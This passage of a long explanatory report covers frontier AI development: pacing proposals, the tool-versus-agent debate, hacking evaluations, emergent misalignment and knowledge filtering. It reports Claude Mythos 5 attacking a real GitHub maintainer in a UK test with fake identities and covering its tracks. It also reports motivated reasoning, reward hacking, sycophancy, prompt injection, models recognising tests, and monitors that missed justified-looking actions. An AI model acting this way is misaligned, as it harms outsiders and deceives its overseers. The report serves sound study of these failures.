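In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They wanted to make a joint slowdown possible, and did not ask their own employers to stop first.

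On 12 September, Amodei called for the industry to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, disagreed. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, and METR found that Anthropic's progress was twice as fast as before. A laboratory that expects its rivals to continue would behave this way whichever set of preferences it had, so critics can't infer hypocrisy from this behaviour alone.

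Six days after Amodei's call, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the leaders' public support for a slowdown was an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back a product, because doing so harms customers, so a private slowdown could be legally risky even if every laboratory wanted one. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for talks about safety. Altman said safety work did not need to wait for a waiver. In *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded to the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

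Legislation would avoid the problem by binding every American laboratory at once. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposed a general pause. According to Zvi, Anthropic will host evaluators voluntarily but wants the other measures to apply to the whole industry. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain.

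By then the leading American companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House. According to Hindustan Times, they promised stronger internal controls, monitoring and detection. These measures may make each new model safer, but they don't limit how quickly anyone can build the next one.

American law can't bind Chinese laboratories, whose best open-weight models are some months behind the American frontier. A single delay of 60 to 90 days would probably fit within that lead, but a delay before every new generation could use it up unless Chinese developers waited too. It would be difficult to verify that they were waiting. Anthropic points out that training runs use general-purpose equipment and are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that the treaties limiting missiles took decades of work on inspection and trust.

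China's government may not want an unlimited race either. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The essay is some evidence against the common assumption that China would race regardless of what the United States did, though it does not commit the government to anything.

### Critics of the goal

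*Stop treating "AGI" as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) argues that general intelligence is a poor goal for science. People mean different things by the term, so they can seem to agree on a goal when they don't, and nobody can design a clear test of progress towards it. The paper also describes a "goal lottery", similar to Hooker's hardware lottery, in which goals gain support because of money and circumstance rather than merit. It warns that developers who promise a system for everything can put off deciding what it is for and whom it should serve. The paper recommends specific goals, chosen with help from more disciplines and from the people affected.

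The charge of vagueness is partly fair, since OpenAI's charter, Morris and colleagues' grid and Anthropic's "closing the loop" describe three different achievements. But the work has been easier to test than the goal. Laboratories reached specific results, including GPT-3's arithmetic, Claude's repairs to crashing training jobs and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, while pursuing a goal they never properly defined.

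O'Sullivan (2025) argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that talk of a coming superintelligence turns questions about companies' accountability, lost jobs and biased software into abstract puzzles about control. He says it also makes the companies look like the only people who can protect everyone from what they are building. In his view, this role conveniently requires enormous investment, little regulation and power in few hands.

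Altman's 2015 email supports part of this. If nobody can stop AI, building it needs no further justification, and people only have to decide who should do it first. The same argument appeals to investors, who would rather own part of an inevitable technology than miss it. The argument is also partly self-fulfilling, because each new company gave the others another rival to fear. OpenAI's founders wanted an alternative to Google, Amodei and others left OpenAI to start Anthropic, and Musk started xAI.

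The developers reply that they take the danger and the choice seriously. Anthropic writes that recursive self-improvement "is not inevitable" and that the world should have the option to pause. In his November plan, Amodei asks for much more regulation. This counts against O'Sullivan's account, though Sacks suspects that such rules would also suit the largest companies.

Some people with nothing to sell also believe in rapid progress. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, is sceptical of imminent superintelligence but notes that independent AI pioneers and successful forecasters take it seriously. In 2022, a group of forecasters with excellent records gave AI a 2.3% chance of achieving a gold-medal score at the mathematics olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July 2025. Williams thinks the best sceptical arguments are mostly about how fast and how far AI will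 go, rather than its direction.

This reply is strongest as an answer to whether one company should stop alone. It is a much weaker answer to Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, who ask why so much of the field's money and talent should serve this goal at all. Even if a laboratory honestly believes that its rivals will build general AI anyway, it should still answer that question.

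## Why general models were turned into agents

After pretraining, a model only predicts text. It has no task to complete and can't affect anything unless a person acts on what it writes. Laboratories that wanted AI to do research, or to earn money from long jobs, needed models that could work without a person at every step. They added two more kinds of training, then tools, a loop and a memory, and each addition made new failures possible.

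### From predictor to agent

Training on human preferences came first. In this method, used for InstructGPT, a second network learns to score answers as people would. If two answers score *r*₁ and *r*₂, the chance that a person prefers the first is usually modeled as 1/(1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)). Training the assistant for high scores makes it helpful, but it can also teach it to flatter users, because people like to hear that they are right.

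Even a slight human preference for agreement can have a large effect on a model. Suppose people prefer an answer that agrees with them 60% of the time over an equally accurate one that doesn't. The gap in scores between the two answers is ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. Developers usually penalise a model for moving too far from its original behaviour. With a penalty of strength β, training in the idealised case multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by e^(0.41/β). If β is 0.1 and the two answers started out equally likely, the model ends up giving the agreeable answer about 58 times as often as the other. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much.

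Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as maths problems and programs with tests, rewards a model for succeeding rather than for making a good impression. It teaches the model to notice when an approach fails and try another. But the grader checks only what its designers thought to check. A program can pass ten tests by recognising the ten inputs and printing stored answers. If one attempt in 20 solves the problem and one in two uses this trick, training reinforces the trick ten times as often as the real solution.

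*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book warning about superintelligence, argues that training models to be more effective also tends to make them more driven. It gives the example of OpenAI's o1, which escaped its test environment to fix broken tests.

Tools let a model act. The model writes a command in an agreed format, and ordinary software runs it and adds the result to the model's text. The model still produces only tokens, but a wrong token can now delete a file. Tools also expose the model to text written by strangers. A web page may contain hidden instructions for any AI that reads it, an attack called **prompt injection**. The model receives these instructions in the same stream of text as its owner's instructions.

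In its system card for Claude Mythos 5, a model with strong cybersecurity skills, Anthropic reported the best result yet on one outside test of resistance to prompt injection. Anthropic also found that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Studies of the model's internal workings indicated that it was aware at the time that it was doing something it should not.

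Acting and observing in a loop lets a model recover from its mistakes and finish jobs as long as those METR measures, but it also gives the model many more chances to do harm. If the owner would have forbidden one in 10,000 of a model's actions, a chat with ten replies has a 0.1% chance of including such an action. A job with 1,000 actions has a 9.5% chance (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰), and the owner may see only the final result.

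Long jobs eventually produce more text than a model can take in at once. In **compaction**, the model writes a summary of its work so far and continues from that. Some systems also save notes for later sessions. If the summary records a wrong guess as a fact, the model can keep relying on it after losing the evidence that would have exposed the mistake.

### The debate over tools and agents

Years before developers built such agents, Holden Karnofsky argued that they might not be necessary. He then helped run GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and was criticising the Singularity Institute, a group that wanted to design a safe superintelligent agent. Karnofsky (2012), in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, took Google Maps as his model. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver is free to ignore it. An agent would do the same calculation and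 then drive the car. His argument has three premises:

1. Software can nearly always calculate the best action without carrying it out, so programmers can replace the instruction to act with an instruction to explain.
2. A program that only explains its calculations has no overall goal, and therefore no reason to trick its user.
3. Even a very intelligent AI would be extremely useful as a tool, including for working out how to make agents safe.

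He concluded that tools would be much safer than agents, and that people should expect advanced AI to work as a tool by default.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute, had already argued that an AI needs goals even to answer questions, because it has to decide what to learn and how to think. In his *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, he classed Karnofsky's tool as a kind of "oracle", a question-answering AI, although Karnofsky had tried to distinguish the two. *Tools want to become agents* adds the objection that if someone asks a planning tool how best to use their resources, the most capable of those resources may be the tool itself, so the best plan may be to let it act.

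Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, made a broader case in 2016 that agents would outcompete tools. It rests on two premises:

1. Acting pays. An agent doesn't have to wait for a person to approve each step, so it is faster and more valuable than a tool.
2. A system that chooses its own computations and data learns better than one that has to accept whatever people give it.

### What happened to the premises

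Karnofsky was right that calculation and action can be separated, since the same model can work as a chatbot or as an agent. But this also made agents easy to build. In 2012, several commenters on his argument predicted that anyone with a good tool could turn it into an agent, and developers did so by running a chatbot in a loop.

His claim that a tool has no reason to trick anyone has held up less well. A language model answering a question isn't calculating how to maximise some quantity, so he described today's chatbots better than critics who assumed that any advanced AI would have a built-in goal. However, training did maximise a score, and a flattering chatbot can mislead its user even if it can only display text.

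ChatGPT was already successful when it could do little more than answer its users, which supports the claim that tools are useful. But nobody has shown that advice from a tool is enough to make agents safe.

The demand for programming agents such as Claude Code strongly supports Branwen's commercial premise. *If Anyone Builds It* also says companies moved to agents because users wanted them and they made business sense. Karnofsky had considered that competitors might race to build agents, and answered that this called for security measures to stop people from launching unsafe ones. Companies instead sold agents to the public. But people still contributed to most code changes at Google in September 2026, so much of the work is done by a mixture of agent and tool that neither Branwen nor Karnofsky emphasised.

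The premise about learning holds for training but has less to do with how people use the finished model. Reasoning models support it, since they choose what to try and learn from their own attempts. But a model can make these choices in a closed environment, without access to the internet or anyone's email, as AlphaGo did when it played against itself. Pretraining, which still provides much of a model's breadth, also uses data that people selected. The benefits to learning therefore explain why laboratories trained models by trial and error, but the commercial benefits better explain why they let the finished models act.

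### The UK's test of Claude Mythos 5

Training, tools, the loop and memory all contributed to an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. In July 2026, AISI gave seven models a cybersecurity exercise in which they had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents went beyond the limits of the exercise in 10 of the 122 runs, taking 19 actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

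In the worst case, Mythos 5 failed to get into the network and turned to a real open-source project on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. It submitted a malicious change and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. One agent also left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and agents in later runs found and used them. The messages worked as a memory between sessions, though nobody had designed them for that.

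The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. Its security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped all the runs within about an hour.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access to download tools, so they had not escaped. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking and had not specifically told the agents to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the exercise as unsolvable within the limits. The faulty prompt can't fully explain the behaviour, because agents behaved the same way in some runs with correct instructions.

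AISI stresses that the public doesn't get models in this form, but the test conditions were less artificial for Mythos 5 than for most models. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Anthropic supplies Mythos 5 to invited cybersecurity partners without the safety filters built into Fable 5, its public counterpart.

### Replaying the attack

To find out why Mythos 5 attacked, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) returned to the point just before it submitted the malicious code (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). They had the model summarise its work. The summary used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people and systems, so the researchers replaced those words with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. In some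 runs they let the model continue, while another program made up the responses to its commands so that nothing reached the internet. In other runs they asked the model about the attack.

After about four additions of evidence that the target was real, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. Yet when the researchers let it continue, it kept attacking in every run, even with all 16 additions. A section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced this to three runs out of 25, which is still too many for a model with access to the internet.

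This experiment gives some support to Karnofsky's argument, because the same model was safer as an adviser than as an agent. A person who asked Mythos 5 about the plan would often have received a good reason to stop it. Five other models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, also frequently attacked in situations where they answered that attacking would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on the question, though. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models, all from Anthropic.

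Mythos 5 did not give reliable advice either. It often answered that the maintainer was simulated, and gave bad reasons. One was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers use such files. Another was that a proper exercise would never involve attacking a stranger, so the maintainer couldn't be one. This assumes that the attack was part of the exercise, which was the point in question.

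All the clearly invalid reasons that Järviniemi and colleagues found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made it acceptable to continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training encouraged it. If a false belief helps a model finish its task, a grader that checks only the result will reward the belief too. This remains a hypothesis because the researchers had no detailed information about Anthropic's training.

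In simulations from summer 2026, Anthropic distinguished harmful compliance, in which a model carries out a harmful request, from agentic misalignment, in which it pursues motives of its own. The GitHub attack fits neither description well. Nobody asked for it, but the model seems to have been trying to finish the job AISI had given it.

### Whether newer models behave better

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises. The table gives the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason in its chain of thought when it did not.

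| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
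| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 did far better, but they also raised the possibility that they were being tested much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of its runs. The newer models may be better behaved, better at recognising tests, or both. GPT-6 Astra is also hard to judge, because in 89% of its runs it said that the results of its commands were fabricated. It might act differently with real ones.

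GPT-5.5's zero rate is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because GPT-5.5 mostly held back when it met or expected practical obstacles, which a more capable model might overcome. The rate rose with each of the two later OpenAI models, although both usually gave better reasons when they refrained.

Anthropic's own tests also found an improvement, but a smaller one for Mythos 5.1. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83% of replays from one point in the July run, compared with 0–13% for three other models. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulation runs, down from roughly 80% with Mythos 5. That 30% is about 100 times the rate in AISI's 100 exercises. The two tests used different situations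 and counted different actions, so neither figure measures how often the model would misbehave in ordinary work.

### Breadth, autonomy and access

The GitHub attack depended on breadth because it combined programming, research into the project's maintainers and persuasive writing. A system that could only scan code for flaws might have found a weakness, but it could not have invented people to argue with the maintainer. But breadth doesn't explain why Mythos 5 attacked so often, since Opus 5.5 is also a general model and never tried to deliver malicious code in the 100 exercises. How likely a model was to attack depended on its training and perhaps on whether it suspected a test.

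The behaviour had time to develop because the model was working autonomously. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise as it ran, so nobody had to approve the fake accounts or the messages to strangers. A person reviewing those actions would probably have stopped them. Automatic monitoring might also have helped. Anthropic said its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. But in a separate incident at Anthropic, one of its monitors would probably have missed what Mythos 5 did, because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions look justified.

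The model's access most directly determined whether its attack harmed anyone. In the replays, Mythos 5 continued the same attack without affecting anyone, because its commands went to a simulator. Cutting off the internet would have protected the maintainer whatever the model was trying to do. But organisations can be wrong about what access they have given. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude got into outsiders' systems without permission. The evaluators had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet.

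Many commercial agents also need access to be useful. A programming agent that can't submit code can only give advice. Karnofsky suggested gradually giving a tool more freedom to collect data, with people no longer reviewing a step once it had proved reliable. The July incident shows a weakness in that plan, because reliability with one model may not carry over to the next. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and admits it did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models became more capable.

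## Dangerous skills that come with general training

In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project using skills that customers pay for. Anthropic had seen the same overlap between useful and dangerous skills three months earlier in another model, Claude Mythos Preview. Training a model to write better software will probably also make it better at breaking into software.

### Hacking skill from better programming

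Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 as a general-purpose model, but at first gave it only to selected companies and open-source developers because of its skill at computer security. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model for this skill, which they attribute to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy.

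The change was largest in writing exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to do something the software should prevent. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, was good at finding flaws, but it turned the ones it had found in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits when Anthropic repeated the experiment. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model to find serious flaws overnight and had a complete exploit by morning.

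Outside researchers soon built harder tests, including ExploitGym, which has 898 flaws that developers have since fixed. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with two hours for each flaw, Mythos Preview exploited 157 in the intended way and Opus 4.6 exploited 15.

Only Anthropic knows what it trained the model on, and the word "explicitly" leaves room for some security-related training. Practice at fixing bugs, for example, could easily have included security bugs. But the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the same pattern in OpenAI's GPT-5.5, another general-purpose model with exceptional hacking skill. So a company can end up with a model that is good at hacking without setting out to build one, though both companies certainly wanted their models to be excellent at programming.

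### AISI's tests up to December 2026

The AI Security Institute has tested models' hacking skills since 2023, and in early 2024 the best models could barely do beginners' tasks. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of expert-level tasks, which no model could do before April 2025. A later report, dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, gives 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 71.4% for GPT-5.5, so the two performed about equally well.

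Those tasks test one skill at a time. AISI also builds simulated networks, called ranges, in which a model must carry out a whole attack.

| Range | Model | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (small, weakly defended company) | Claude Opus 4.6 | None |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 or 3 of 10 (reports differ) |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
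| Cooling Tower (industrial controls) | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (well-protected company) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | Every completed run |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The results for the later version of Mythos Preview come from a news article, *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

The Last Ones has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. As with Aguirre's 20-step job, a small gain in reliability at each step greatly raises the chance of finishing. If every step were equally hard and a model had one try at each, it would need to get 96.3% of steps right to finish three runs in ten, and 98.4% to finish six in ten. Real steps differ in difficulty, and models can often retry, so these figures are only illustrative.

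The AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building Zero Energy, a hardened cyber range, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Its designers had not planted any route in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it by finding their own routes without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

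The test was still easier than a real attack on a well-run company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. The network had no defenders, cloud services or real users. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But AISI thinks larger budgets or human guidance could make the models more dangerous than its test showed.

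OpenAI's safety rules have a "Critical" level for cyber skills. A model reaches it if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level.

### Why the same skill can help or harm

Carlini and colleagues found that the improvements that made Mythos Preview better at patching flaws also made it better at exploiting them. The two tasks require much the same skills. A programmer repairing a flaw has to find it, understand what it allows an attacker to do, and check that the repair works, most reliably by trying the attack. A criminal needs the same understanding and the same attack program, and differs mainly in lacking the owner's permission.

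They expect defenders to gain more in the end, and they compare AI to fuzzers, programs that find flaws by feeding software huge numbers of odd inputs. Fuzzers worried people at first because attackers could use them too, but developers now rely on them to find flaws before release. The comparison is reasonable for the long run, but defenders also have to repair the flaws they find, while an attacker needs only one that is still open. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, developers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the possible flaws the model had found.

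The overlap also makes harmful requests hard to block. Suppose that one in 1,000 requests for help with an exploit comes from a criminal, and that a filter stops 99% of criminals' requests but also 5% of everyone else's. Out of 100,000 requests, it would stop 99 from criminals and 4,995 from legitimate users. A company can loosen the filter and help more criminals, or keep it and block about 50 legitimate requests for each criminal one. Companies face the same choice with biology, since knowledge of viruses helps people make both vaccines and weapons.

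### Emergent misalignment

General training can also spread bad behavior from one task to many others. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect the researchers called **emergent misalignment**.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect and found that it extends well beyond code. They trained copies of GPT-4o on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When asked how to make money quickly, the copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. Rewarding a reasoning model for wrong answers had a similar effect, even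 though a reward carries much less information than a written example.

According to the leading explanation, a model learns to imitate many kinds of people, including villains, because pretraining has it predict stories, arguments and online chat. Post-training then makes it answer as one character, the helpful assistant. Bad advice fits a malicious character better, so training the model on bad advice makes it more likely to write like that character in other ways too.

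Suppose 99.9% of a model's answers come from a helpful assistant and 0.1% from a malicious character. The assistant slips insecure code into 1% of its programs, and the malicious character into 50%. By Bayes' rule, each insecure program multiplies the odds of the malicious character by 50. The malicious character's share rises to about 5% after one example, 71% after two and 99% after three. Real training changes parameters gradually and needs far more examples, but it pushes in the same direction. If a teacher had asked for insecure code to show a class, a helpful assistant would write it too, so the odds would hardly change.

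Wang and colleagues found evidence for this account inside the models. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's internal activity into parts people can often interpret. One of these parts, a "toxic persona" feature, was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned copies behave better.

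In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) blocked a similar structure during training, and the share of broadly misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Blocking a random structure of the same size had no effect. However, blocking the persona structure also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad habit, and the experiment used only one model.

Villains in the training text may only partly explain emergent misalignment. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced the persona features to web stories about villains and domination. Further training on those stories did not reliably make models misaligned, but training on artificial questions and answers based on them did. Perhaps a model learns how to behave from the questions and answers, while the stories only teach it how villains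 behave. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) suggests that the training that causes misalignment also damages a model's ability to keep different characters apart.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the effect is uneven across questions. When Wang and colleagues trained a model on real programming tasks where it could cheat, it became more deceptive but not broadly malicious. Repairs can spread too. About 200 good examples were enough to reverse the damage from training on insecure code. A company that adapts a general model for car advice should still test it on many unrelated topics.

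### Errors shared between products

A fault in a general model can reach every product built on it. If Claude misunderstands a tax rule, accountants at hundreds of firms could make the same mistake in the same week. Separate narrow systems would probably make more mistakes in total, but they would be different mistakes. Sharing one model also makes repairs easier, because Anthropic can fix the fault once for everyone.

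Shared faults matter most when one AI system checks another. Suppose a model makes a serious mistake in 4% of the letters it writes for a hospital, and a second model that checks them misses 10% of those mistakes. Then 0.4% of the letters go out with a serious mistake. If the second model is built from the same base model as the first, and misses half of the mistakes because it would have made them itself, the rate is 2%.

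Buying the second model from another company helps only partly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but the errors of the most accurate models were strongly correlated even across companies.

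### Narrow systems can be dangerous too

A system that only handles molecules may still be very dangerous, even though it can't give malicious financial advice or invent people to deceive a programmer. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2022) showed this with software from a small American drug company. The software proposes molecules and normally rejects those it predicts will be toxic. For a conference on chemical and biological weapons, the researchers made it favour toxic ones instead. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules above their chosen threshold, including the nerve agent VX and new molecules it predicted would be even more toxic.

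The researchers made none of the listed chemicals, and predictions of this kind are often wrong. Anyone using such a list would still need materials, equipment and skilled chemists. But the experiment shows that a narrow system isn't automatically safe, because software built for a single purpose identified possible chemical weapons when that purpose was reversed.

Models that design proteins or DNA raise similar concerns. Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen for dangerous sequences. In 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers (Wittmann et al.) reported in *Science* that this software missed many AI-redesigned versions of harmful proteins. Before publishing, the team worked with the screening companies to fix the software, which then caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. As a precaution, the developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from across the tree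 of life, left viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of its training data.

The dangers of a narrow system are easier to foresee. In an afternoon, a chemist can list the main ways to misuse a molecule designer, although Urbina and colleagues admitted that they had never thought about misuse in decades of work. Nobody can make a complete list for Mythos Preview, a general model. A general agent that can run AlphaFold for a biologist could also run a riskier narrow tool for someone else and explain the results.

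### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests and add filters to catch what that training misses. Both leave the dangerous knowledge in the model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove these protections with a little more training, so several groups have tried to keep that knowledge out from the start.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, after removing text related to biological weapons. They first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list, such as "pathogen". The simpler version of the filter deleted all the flagged documents, which made up 8.4% of the pretraining documents. In the more careful version, a small language model checked the flagged documents in the data for the last part of training and restored the harmless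 ones. This checking took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

The filtered models did much worse than an unfiltered model on questions about dangerous biology, but about as well on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to undo the filtering by training the models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed. The filtering was still effective after 10,000 training steps, whereas protections that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred.

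O'Brien and colleagues admit that this is not much training in absolute terms. It used about 0.05% as much text as the original training and took 17 hours on two chips. They think good text would be harder to get than computing power, because experts had spent more than $200,000 on the collection the researchers used and its related tests.

A more basic weakness of filtering is that it doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information it is given. When the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models could use it just as well as the unfiltered one could. An agent with a search engine can therefore look up some of what its developer removed. A second method, which disrupts the model's processing of dangerous subjects, blocked the use of supplied passages. But no combination of defences withstood extra training and supplied passages at once.

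### Knowledge in removable parameters

Filters also make mistakes. When O'Brien and colleagues set their classifier to catch 98% of the dangerous text, only 44% of the documents it flagged were dangerous. A developer therefore has to throw away useful science or let some dangerous text through.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, a study done at Anthropic, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tested a way to reduce that drawback. They reserved a small part of the network for the unwanted subject, biology. When the model trained on text labelled as biology, only the reserved parameters could change. On some of the text labelled as other subjects, they switched those parameters off so the rest of the network learned to work without them. After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero.

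This can work even if the labels are incomplete. The reserved parameters already help to predict biology, so an unlabelled biology article mostly changes those parameters. With filtering alone, any article the filter misses changes parameters throughout the network.

The researchers trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. It lost more biology than models trained on filtered data that performed equally well on other subjects. Restoring normal performance in biology took 92 million tokens of further training, compared with 13 million after a leading method for erasing knowledge from a finished model. Models trained on filtered data needed about as much, 85 to 92 million tokens, so the new method's main advantage is that it still works when some of the data is mislabeled.

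It also made training on general knowledge about 6% less efficient. On a $1 billion training run, that would cost about $60 million if the percentage stayed the same. Nobody knows whether it would, because Kimi K3 has about 11,000 times as many parameters as the test model.

A later method from AE Studio and Anthropic lets a developer keep the knowledge for trusted users. *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a network with a removable module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Turning each module on or off gives 2⁴ = 16 versions from one training run. A vaccine laboratory could use a version with virology while the public used one without it. With filtering alone, a developer would have to train each of the 16 versions separately.

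The method matched filtering at every size from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and removing a module had more effect in the larger models. But the researchers measured only how well the models predicted text, not what they could do. Anthropic has not used the method in any Claude model it sells and isn't sure it ever will.

### Why facts are easier to remove than reasoning

The result of a virus experiment may appear in only a few papers. If a developer removes them from the training data, the model can't easily work out the result by reasoning, since the original researchers had to do the experiment to learn it. A developer can't remove the ability to reason in the same way, because a model practises following causes, testing guesses and noticing mistakes on nearly every kind of text, and then again in reinforcement learning.

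O'Brien and colleagues also distinguish precise knowledge from general tendencies, such as a willingness to write insults. Earlier researchers who filtered out toxic text sometimes found that their models became easier to manipulate, perhaps because a model has to recognise harmful behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well only for knowledge. The research on emergent misalignment fits this view, since villains appear throughout human writing and removing them all would mean removing much of literature and history.

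Hacking skill mostly can't be confined to a removable module. A developer could put text about known attacks in one, and removing it would take away some facts useful for hacking. But if Anthropic is right that Mythos Preview's hacking skill came from general gains in code, reasoning and autonomy, the model could still read an unfamiliar program and notice what its programmer had overlooked. Removing that ability would ruin the product. Anthropic acknowledges that some dangerous skills may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

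Biological weapons are probably a better target, because making one depends on many specific facts and laboratory details. But a model that reasons well may still fill some gaps from first principles or by searching. The experiments used small models and mostly tested recall and prediction, so they can't show how much a frontier model would work out for itself.

### How EU law regulates general models

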